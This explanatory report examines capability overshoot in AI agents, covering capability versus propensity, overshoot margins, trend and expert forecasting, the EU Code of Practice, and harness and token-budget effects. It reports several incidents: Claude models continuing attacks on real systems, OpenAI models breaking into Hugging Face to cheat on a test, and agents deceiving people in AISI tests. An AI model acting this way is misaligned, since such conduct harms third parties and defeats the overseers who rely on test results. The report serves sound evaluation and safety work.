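# Capability overshoot in AI agents and what it implies for capability thresholds

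## What capability overshoot means

Capability overshoot occurs when an AI agent does something its evaluators had assumed it could not do. The term is a descriptive label, not a standard one, and it is narrower than surprise at an agent's behaviour in general. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reported a case of this broader surprise from July 2026, when some agents in a routine cybersecurity test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deceived real people to a degree the institute had not foreseen. Most well-documented cases of overshoot come from tests and from laboratories' own use of their models, and few come from products in customers' hands.

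An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that acts over many steps towards a goal. Its harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory, instructions and a budget of time or computation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI testing, uses "evaluation" for the whole process of measuring a model's performance, from the test conditions and tasks to the grading and reporting. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), testing an agent requires harnesses to present the tasks, sandboxes (walled-off computing environments) to limit what the agent can reach, and scoring functions to grade what it produces. Log analysis is a common way to check this setup.

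Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. METR (2024), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, pointed out that other people may later improve a model by fine-tuning, prompting or otherwise modifying it, which is why testers need elicitation. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the assessments in developers' frameworks check for prespecified capabilities, and that the results inform later decisions.

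### Capability, propensity and authorisation

Accounts of incidents often conflate capability (whether a system can do something), propensity (whether it tends to do it) and authorisation (whether it was allowed to). Capability and propensity are properties of the system. Authorisation depends on the people and rules around it, so the same act by the same agent may be allowed in one test and forbidden in another.

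Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity tests shows the difference between capability and propensity. Three Claude models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment let them reach the systems of real organisations, none of which had authorised this. According to Help Net Security, the models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified real production systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would amount to a real attack, but then went back to concluding that it was in a simulation. An internal research prototype concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after going further than Anthropic would have wanted. All three had the capability to get in, but they differed in propensity, which is what they went on to do.

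CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, notes that a model may obediently help a malicious user do harm, and that another may break rules while trying to be helpful. Overshoot can likewise occur without misbehaviour, as when an agent solves a problem that its evaluators set and were confident it would fail.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference between capability and propensity a mathematical form. They start from a standard model in educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task depends on the test-taker's ability $\theta$ and the task's difficulty $b$:

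$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $a$ sets how sharply success rises with ability. When $\theta$ equals $b$ the chance of success is one half, and more ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

In this second formula, $\theta$ is the strength of a tendency, such as risk aversion, and $A$ is a scaling factor. Success is likely only when the tendency lies between the lower limit $b_l$ and the upper limit $b_u$, because a system can fail by being either too reckless or too cautious. As $b_u$ goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the first one. In experiments on six families of models, the two kinds of measurement together predicted results better than either did alone.

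A system can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because it is not inclined to use it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system with strong communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate, which would do badly on persuasion tasks. An evaluator who reads that failure as inability will set expectations too low. If the system later exceeds them, the apparent overshoot may reflect a new inclination to use a skill it already had. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the EU's AI Code of Practice among several sources that recommend treating propensities as key to explaining and predicting behaviour.

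### What it takes to have a capability

Saying that an agent exceeded its expected abilities requires an account of what it means to be able to do something. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) borrow one from the philosophy of human action: a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". In their sense, a model tries to do a task when aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output, which requires no inner will. One can test for this by changing the input and checking that the output responds to changes that matter to the task but not to others.

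In their example, someone instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks it for 23 plus 34. The answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add, because the model would also answer 57 if asked for 24 plus 34. Cases involving agents are less clear-cut. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat on a test. The resulting score was no longer useful as evidence of the skill being tested, although the break-in was evidence of hacking skill.

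The word "reliably" also has to be defined by a success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses success probability to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a task, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is still about 3/128, or 2.3 per cent. Another thousand attempts could produce about twenty successes without contradicting the earlier result. The success rate that counts as a capability depends on the stakes, and Harding and Sharadin allow that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be cause for concern.

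Competence is having an ability, and performance is displaying it on a given occasion. A person who can tell a genuine vase from a forgery does not lose the skill in a badly lit room. An agent's harness often hides its abilities in a similar way. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports that in many agent evaluations, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore ask evaluators to report the whole "operational context" of a test, including the auxiliary tools and the inference budget (the limit on the system's output or queries).

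On Harding and Sharadin's full definition, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. An evaluator needs to find only one such set to show that a model has a capability, but would have to rule out every prompt, tool and budget that anybody might ever use to show that it doesn't. METR warned that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling can bring out. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace that tests give only a lower bound on capability. The top of an expected range is therefore always partly a judgement.

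An old philosophical objection to defining ability as what someone would succeed at if they tried is that a person with a phobia might succeed if they tried, yet be unable to bring themselves to try. Philosophers disagree about whether that person has the ability. But safety work needs to treat a model trained to refuse dangerous requests as able to carry them out, since a different prompt may get past the refusal.

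A harder problem for agents is deciding whether a capability belongs to the model alone or to the model together with the software around it, called the harness. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function and treat the harness as background, so a better harness would reveal a competence the model already had. They also accept that a very complex harness can amount to a new system. A claim of overshoot therefore has to name the harness, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the evaluators misjudged the model or tested a different agent.

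### The definition and the margin

This report's own working definition of capability overshoot is demonstrated competence above the upper end of what an agent's evaluators expected or assumed. Lucky guesses and answers copied from a key don't count as demonstrated competence. The evaluators must have held the expectation before the result. Overshoot is also relative to a particular group of evaluators, because a score that astonishes one team may be what another team predicted.

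The AISI test is a doubtful case of overshoot under this definition. AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, but that figure measures how often they did so, and AISI had given them internet access. Help Net Security reports that the agents' unprompted deception was surprising. That surprise concerns their propensity, and it counts as overshoot only to the extent that the agents also showed skill the testers had assumed they lacked.

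In this report, "deployed" also includes internal deployment and privileged-access testing. In internal deployment, an organisation uses its own model before or without releasing it. In privileged-access testing, evaluators work with a version that ordinary customers do not get, such as one with some safety filters switched off.

Where ability comes as a quantity without a fixed maximum, the size of an overshoot is easy to express. The usual measure for agents is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If $x$ is the observed value and $u$ the upper end of the expected range, the margin is

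$$m = \log_2\!\left(\frac{x}{u}\right)$$

Suppose evaluators expect a time horizon between two and four hours and measure eight. The margin is $\log_2(8/4) = 1$, or one doubling. A result of three hours gives a negative margin and so no overshoot, even though it is above the low end of the range. Counting in doublings suits a quantity that grows by doubling, because the margin can then be converted into time. If horizons double every four months, an agent with a margin of 1 has arrived four months ahead of the evaluators' highest forecast. Any error in the measurement carries over to the margin. If the eight-hour measurement had a confidence interval from three to twenty hours, the margin would range from about −0.4 to 2.3, and it would be unclear whether there was an overshoot.

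Success rates need different treatment, since they cannot rise above 100 per cent. Going from 1 to 4 per cent is two doublings, and an agent expected to succeed half the time could never manage more than one. The better question is how improbable the result was under the forecast. If the forecast put the success rate at 5 per cent at most, and the agent succeeds in $k$ of $n$ independent attempts, the probability of doing at least that well is at most

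$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.05^{\,j}\, 0.95^{\,n-j}$$

For four successes in twenty attempts, this comes to about 1.6 per cent. The calculation assumes that attempts do not influence one another, which is not a safe assumption with agents. In AISI's test, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

### Three kinds of exceeded expectation

Overshoot is clearest when someone wrote down a forecast before the test, as a range or a probability, and the result fell above it. Both calculations then apply without adjustment, and people can dispute only whether the measurement is sound.

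An agent may also exceed the ceiling of a test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, observes that two systems scoring 99 per cent may differ in capability if the test discriminates poorly among high performers. The hardest tasks in a suite limit the time horizon it can measure. If those tasks take a skilled person eight hours and the agent completes nearly everything in the suite, its horizon is at least eight hours, and the margin calculated from that figure is a minimum. Raising the ceiling can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. He told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that to build it responsibly his team would have to buy information on software flaws unknown to the makers, at 50,000 to 100,000 dollars each.

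Some expectations are never written down. Burden argues that evaluation is a form of prediction, and that declaring a system fit for its purpose predicts how it will behave later. By the same reasoning, engineers who leave an agent running overnight in a sandbox have made a prediction about its ability to get out, even if they don't think of it as one. An escape like that of OpenAI's models in July 2026 exceeds this sort of expectation, but the margin can't be calculated because there is no $u$ to divide by. The expectation has to be inferred from which exits the engineers blocked and how closely they watched the rest. Hindsight makes that inference unreliable, because people who have just seen an escape tend to remember having worried about one.

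### Why a surprise upwards matters

Developers choose safeguards to match the ability they expect an agent to have. Overestimating that ability leads to heavier safeguards than necessary, which add expense and delay, but if they underestimate it, a safeguard that people are relying on may already have stopped working.

Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, have the same dependence. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises on which they often rest. The first is that a model that does not show a capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it, and the second is that evaluators will see precursors before a dangerous capability arrives. An overshoot found after testing is a counterexample to the first premise. A large overshoot can also undermine the second, because an agent that gains several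 doublings between two tests may pass through the precursor stage unmeasured.

Older safety engineering offers limited help with capability overshoot. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as a system staying within set constraints, and notes that traditional hazard analysis has worked best on largely deterministic systems that do not learn, adapt or develop new capabilities. An AI agent, by contrast, can exceed its assessed capability when someone writes it a better prompt.

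In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a gap, $G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$, between the consequential things AI systems can do at time $t$ and what people and institutions can evaluate, monitor and interrupt. They concede that neither term has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare. When an overshoot occurs, often only the estimate of $C_{\text{AI}}$ jumps. The system may already have had the ability for weeks, behind safeguards built for a weaker system, and the discovery is the first chance to respond.

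How much an overshoot matters depends on which capability it affects and how much margin the safeguards had. According to CSIS, a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. An overshoot of a tenth of a doubling can be serious if the sandbox was only just strong enough to contain the agent, while three doublings in a skill that no safeguard depends on may require only a corrected forecast.

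## How evaluators set the level of competence they expect

The margin of an overshoot depends on $u$, the upper end of the range that evaluators expected, so a careless choice of $u$ produces a misleading margin. Evaluators base anticipated competence, the level of ability they expect of a system, mainly on the previous model's score, trends across several models, expert forecasts, comparisons with skilled people, and the assumptions they make when designing a test. They can combine these sources, but each is prone to a different kind of error.

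### The previous model's score

The easiest expectation to set is that a new model will do about as well as the last one, or a little better. Evaluators choose an allowance for improvement and add it to the older model's result on the same test.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, includes a formal version of this comparison. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code lets a developer class a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. The new model must score no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way that harm could occur, and know of no difference between the models that could materially increase the risk. If the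 model qualifies, the developer is exempt from some duties, including having outside experts evaluate it.

An expectation based on an older model's score repeats any error in that score. If a poor harness lowered the older model's score, the new model may beat the expectation only because someone fixed the harness. The comparison also assumes that the new model differs only slightly from the old one, which is what evaluators are trying to find out.

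Even two versions of the same model can differ a good deal. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then of a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved version of the same model. The newer checkpoint completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack through a long series of steps. It solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. An evaluator who expected the newer checkpoint to fail Cooling Tower because the earlier version had failed would have been wrong.

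### Extrapolating a trend

When several generations of models have taken the same test, evaluators can project their scores forward. The input is a series of dated results, and the output is an expected result for a later date. For time horizons the usual formula is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

where $H_0$ is the horizon at the start, $t$ is the time that has passed and $d$ is the doubling time. Taking logarithms gives $\log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + t/d$, a straight line with slope $1/d$. Evaluators plot the best models' horizons on a logarithmic scale, fit a line and read the doubling time off its slope.

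AISI has done this for cybersecurity. Its tasks ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems, and each task has an estimate of how long a human expert would need. The institute works out each model's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, with a limit per task of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

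In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. That was when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. It also warns that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

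Even so, someone planning a test or a safeguard a year ahead may well use such a curve as a prediction. Over 12 months, an 8-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by $2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$, while a 4.7-month doubling time multiplies it by $2^{12/4.7} \approx 5.9$. Starting from 16 minutes, the slower curve leads to about 45 minutes and the faster one to about 94. An evaluator who planned on the slower curve while the faster one held would be short by about one doubling. In general the shortfall, in doublings, is

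$$t\left(\frac{1}{d_{\text{actual}}} - \frac{1}{d_{\text{assumed}}}\right)$$

so it grows in proportion to the time that has passed since the last measurement.

| Months since last measurement | Growth if horizons double every 8 months | Growth if they double every 4.7 months | Shortfall in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 0.5 |
| 12 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 1.1 |
| 24 | 8 times | 34 times | 2.1 |

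Testing more often therefore helps even an evaluator who has the doubling time wrong. After six months the error is half a doubling, which is within the uncertainty of many measurements. After two years the evaluator expects an agent that can do two hours' work, but the actual agent can do more than eight hours' work.

The fit is uncertain because it rests on few models. AISI checked this by leaving out one model at a time, and its estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over a year, that range implies growth of between 7.6 and 5.3 times, a difference of about half a doubling. But the range doesn't include the 8 months that AISI had estimated only three months earlier. The check shows how much the estimate depends on any one model, but not whether the next model will follow the trend.

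Other measurements support both the faster rate and the later jump above it. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. At a doubling every 4.7 months, 7 months would be about one and a half doublings, but the conversion is rough because the two organisations measure different things. On METR's software tasks, adding Mythos Preview only shortens the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4. The jump may have been larger in cybersecurity than in software work generally, but one model is weak evidence for that.

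AISI can't say precisely how far above its trend the two models were, because the models solved nearly all of its longest tasks. AISI also fitted the trend to results from a simple harness and 2.5 million tokens, so its projection for future models applies only under those conditions.

### Expert forecasts

Experts can consider things that a fitted line leaves out, such as a new training method or a shortage of computer chips. They answer a precisely worded question with a set of probabilities, which organisers often reduce to the median answer.

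The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers the round of November and December 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, the median expert expected the best model to score 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, the figure expected for 2030.

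The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, but the result rests on few problems. According to a comment below the institute's post, GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost 7 percentage points. The commenter adds that the four leading models at the time of the question had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. If a model's true success rate were 14 per cent and its attempts were independent, it would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5 per cent of the time. The question was also about the best score by any model, so a lucky result from any one of them could raise the figure. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and the institute notes that later scores could be lower.

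Repeated forecasting errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck. In a September 2025 paper, the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long texts).

Forecasters did better in the survey reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Their median forecast for 2025 was basically right on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, and on FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems. It was fairly close on OSWorld, where models operate a computer, and on SWE-bench Verified, where they fix faults in real software. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it was 20 percentage points too low. A few dozen respondents explained their reasoning,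 and Epoch's writer guessed that part of the error came from failing to extend existing trends. Some respondents had instead based their forecasts on how hard they expected the benchmark to be.

These results don't support applying the same correction to every expert forecast. Doubling the forecasts would have improved the one for LiveCodeBench Pro but made the ones for FrontierMath and RE-Bench less accurate. The Cybench error suggests an easy check, which is to show experts the trend and ask anyone who expects a slower pace to explain why.

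Treating the median as the top of the expected range would also be a mistake, because a forecaster whose median is 14 per cent thinks a higher score is as likely as a lower one. GPT-5.2's result therefore shows that the panel's median forecast was too low, but it is an overshoot only for forecasters whose upper limit was below 33 per cent. Some panelists had expected much faster progress, with the top quarter of superforecasters predicting a score of at least 60 per cent by 2030.

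This spread of opinion is typical of the panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each expert's own uncertainty accounts for roughly half of the variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half. Suppose that variation means variance in the statistical sense. Then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}} \approx 2\,\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$$

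and the standard deviation for the whole panel is about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.4, times that of a typical member. An evaluator who consults one expert and adopts that person's range will usually end up with a range that is too narrow, even if the expert is honest about being unsure.

A model can be well ahead of a time-horizon forecast before the forecast date without exceeding the forecast value. Suppose the horizon at 80 per cent success is one hour in December, and a panel expects it to reach four hours by the following December. A model then reaches three and a half hours in April. This result alone doesn't overshoot the year-end forecast. But four hours in a year means a doubling every six months, and a steady rise at that rate would have reached only about 1.6 hours by April. The model is more than a doubling ahead of that path. If horizons kept doubling every six months from there, they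 would pass four hours about five weeks later. A team that waited until December to check the forecast would lose about eight months of warning.

### Comparison with human experts

Evaluators also judge how hard a task is by watching people do it or by asking specialists how long it would take. They use the human time or score to rate the task's difficulty, then infer from that rating how likely a model is to succeed. If skilled people need ten hours for a task, and no model has completed one that takes them more than two, it seems safe to expect a model to fail.

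That inference assumes that models and people find the same things hard. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find difficult. A time horizon averages over these differences, so it is a poor guide to any single task. A model with a two-hour horizon may complete a ten-hour task if a person would spend most of that time reading, which the model does in minutes.

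The human times may also be wrong. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. For the six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, it has only a few timed results, and other experts might have been faster or slower.

An error in these times can affect the expected level without affecting the trend. If specialists estimate that every task takes twice as long as it does, every model's horizon will also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time will stay the same because all the horizons change by the same factor. If specialists overestimate only the long tasks, the newest models' horizons will be too long and the older models' will be about right, so progress will look faster than it is. If they underestimate the long tasks, progress will look slower than it is, and evaluators will expect too little of the next model. The long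 tasks have the most influence on expectations for new models, but few people have the patience or budget to time them.

### Assumptions built into a test

Some expectations come from choices evaluators make before testing. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, by Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) of the testing company Pattern Labs, describes a sequence of these choices. Evaluators first choose which decision the test should inform, then identify who might do harm and in what circumstances. From that they work out which abilities would make a critical difference and at what level each becomes dangerous.

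In the paper's running example, an official must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned only with the coming year, a single jurisdiction, and developers who already work at the facilities. These insiders can program and know the facilities, so the evaluators don't need to test for general programming skill or the ability to research a target from outside. They focus on moving from one computer to another within a network. One possible threshold is doing this in a way that standard security products would probably not detect.

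Each of these choices is sensible, and together they focus the test on what matters to the official. They also create an unstated expectation that the abilities left out of the test won't change the decision. The evaluators choose tests based on who they think will use the system and how, and they leave far more untested than they test. This method fails when the users or uses change. An agent acting without an insider, for example, would need to research its target from outside, and the official would have no measurement of that skill. If the agent then showed it, the evaluators would be surprised by an ability they had decided not to test.

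Evaluators also make assumptions when they choose a test's technical details. Gekker and colleagues describe a test in which a model must exploit a security flaw in code to obtain a hidden piece of text. If the flaw appeared in the model's training data, the model may succeed from memory. If it didn't, but the model can search the internet, success may show only that it can use a flaw somebody else has described. Cutting off the internet rules out that explanation, but real attackers have internet access, so a failure without it is weak evidence that an attacker using the model would fail. An evaluator who remembers only that "the model failed the vulnerability test" has forgotten that their expectation depended on the model having no internet access.

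Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to agree on thresholds while designing a test, because disputes are far more damaging once the results are in. The same reasoning applies to expectations. If the team agrees beforehand on which scores would surprise them, nobody can later claim to have expected roughly that score.

### What a usable expectation contains

An evaluator can compare an expectation with a result only if the expectation includes a range, a date, the harness and budget, and the conditions under which it no longer applies. If any of these is missing, people can dispute whether an overshoot has occurred.

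Suppose that in January a team measures a horizon of 30 minutes at 80 per cent success and wants to set an expectation for the end of December. If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it would reach about 85 minutes, which the team takes as the lower end. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it would reach about 176 minutes. The team adds one further doubling in case a new model breaks from the trend as Mythos Preview did, which gives an upper end of about 350 minutes. The team records in its notes that the extra doubling is a judgement.

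Now a model arrives in December with a horizon of eight hours, or 480 minutes. Measured from the team's upper end, the margin is

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{480}{352}\right) \approx 0.4$$

doublings. Another team that had used the 8-month curve alone, with no range around it, would calculate

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{480}{85}\right) \approx 2.5$$

doublings from the same result. A published margin therefore means little unless the forecast appears beside it.

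If the upper end of the range is so high that no plausible result could exceed it, it will never serve as a warning, and safeguards built to match it could be needlessly expensive. Attaching a probability to the upper end helps to prevent this, because the team can then check its forecasts against results. If a team sets each upper end so that it expects a 10 per cent chance of a higher result, about two forecasts in twenty should be exceeded. One overshoot is therefore no proof of bad forecasting, though six in twenty would be hard to excuse. A record with no overshoots doesn't prove that the upper ends are too high, since twenty independent forecasts of this kind would produce none about 12 per cent of the time. Forecasts about AI are also rarely independent, because one strong new model can exceed several at once.

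The date determines which result the team should compare with the forecast. If the team predicts only that an agent will "eventually" manage eight hours' work, it can't later say whether the agent did so earlier or later than expected. The harness and budget determine which agent the forecast describes. In this example, the team might specify the best model it can obtain, a simple harness and 2.5 million tokens per task. If a colleague later gives the model ten times as many tokens and gets a higher score, the team should first check what it would have forecast for that larger budget.

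An expiry condition states when people should stop relying on the expectation. The simplest is a date, such as six months after the last measurement. It can also be an event, such as further training, a connection to a new tool, or a comparable model doing much better than expected elsewhere. Once the condition is met, the old figure may still be right, but the team no longer has grounds for assuming so and should review any safeguard that depended on it. This review is easy to neglect if nobody wrote the expectation down, because there is no expiry date to remind them.

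### Forecasts and safety margins in the EU's Code of Practice

Several of these elements appear as commitments in the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* explains that the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies that sign the chapter define "systemic risk tiers", measurable levels set mainly in terms of what a model can do. For each risk that has tiers, at least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

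Signatories then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may also draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and joint estimates with other providers. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that companies can adapt for their own policies, has a section for these timelines. METR offers the template as an example of how one might follow the Code, not as its view of an ideal framework.

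Other commitments require signatories to look ahead over shorter periods. In its report on a model, a signatory must outline the techniques it intends to use over the next six months to develop the model further, and how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. At least once a year, signatories also review whether their framework suits the models they expect to develop and use over the following 12 months. They also promise to make their best efforts to monitor released models for information relevant to the timelines. Forecasting general trends in algorithms, computing power, data and energy is optional, and is listed as a suggested research method alongside expert interviews and panels.

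The provisions on safety margins deal with the chance that an assessment is too low. Before deciding that a risk is acceptable, signatories allow for improvements in capability after the assessment and for the possibility that testers failed to bring out everything the model could do. They also consider whether someone might get around the safeguards and how accurate similar assessments have been. To judge that accuracy properly, a company will have to keep its old forecasts and compare them with what happened.

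The European Commission's text gives no figure for the margin, only the standard that it be appropriate to the risk, so each company picks its own. Suppose a tier begins at a horizon of eight hours and a company's best model has a measured horizon of two hours, which is two doublings short. If horizons double every 8 months, the company can expect to reach the tier in 16 months, but if they double every 4.7 months, it has a little over 9. Setting aside one doubling in case its testers missed something halves the remaining time, to 8 months or 4.7. Signatories normally update the report on their most capable model at least every six months, so on the faster trend that time could run out before the next routine update.

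The Code also requires some updates outside the regular schedule. Signatories must list the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case for a model would no longer hold, and update their report if one of those conditions occurs. Further training, access to additional tools and more computing power at the time of use are all grounds for an update if they materially change what the model can do. When a company deliberately makes such a change to a model already on the market, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. These provisions work much like an expiry condition on a forecast.

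The Code requires less for individual tests. Its timelines cover when models will cross tiers, and it doesn't explicitly require companies to record an expected score before running a test, such as a cybersecurity exercise. The Code does commit companies to open-ended testing meant to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's abilities, which can reveal surprises that no one thought to forecast.

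Outsiders often won't be able to tell how accurate the companies' forecasts are. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their reports and an unredacted copy of their framework, including its timelines. They publish a summary only when this is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. The AI Office is therefore better placed than independent researchers to compare what a company expected with what its models later did.

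## Why agents do better than expected

Errors in test scores carry over into the forecasts based on them, and those scores are often too low. The elicitation gap is $S^* - S$, where $S$ is the score evaluators measured and $S^*$ is the best score anyone could get from the same model by changing its harness, budget or instructions. Nobody can observe $S^*$ directly, so when another team gets a higher score from the same model, this shows only that the gap was at least the difference between the two scores.

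An agent can improve without further training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't depend on advances in the base model. These can come from more computing power when the agent runs, added software such as a better harness, or access to restricted assets. They argue that governing AI model by model becomes less effective as more progress comes from such gains.

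### Harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules by playing, without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent under the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent under the Provider Adapter harness. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

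Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". Its best result in the Standard harness, at full reasoning effort, was 34 points lower. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about 19,000 dollars against 26,000, so a large budget does not guarantee that testers have found out what a model can do.

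OpenAI had met the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's low scores puzzled researchers, so they looked through its attempts. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

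OpenAI has an interest in high scores, and ARC Prize had good reason to use a plain harness, since it wanted to compare companies' models under the same conditions. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the improvement was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. But the 99.9 per cent figure is a better guide to what Astra could do for a skilled user, because skilled users will turn on the settings that help.

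The effect also appears outside puzzles and in older models. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of one common type of software flaw. With another team's harness, the same model exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and 100 per cent when allowed several.

In its elicitation guidelines, METR recommends sorting an agent's failures by how easy they would be to fix. Some are spurious, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, or an agent submitting an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. Evaluators should fix these and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They should count real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, if their best efforts don't remove them. METR also lists trade-offs, where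 a fix helps on one kind of task and hurts on another. It described the scheme as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

The guidelines also ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR suggests checking this later by having a second team try to find one. That gives evaluators some evidence about the size of the gap, although the second team may miss the same improvements as the first.

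### Token budgets

AISI stops its standard cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable across models, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, and thinks performance there would probably keep improving with more.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' time horizon at 80 per cent success from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is $\log_2(14/2) \approx 2.8$ doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI had estimated earlier. Lyptus Research found a similar effect at 50 per cent success. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon in Lyptus's cyber tests rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the model had 10 million tokens instead of 2 million.

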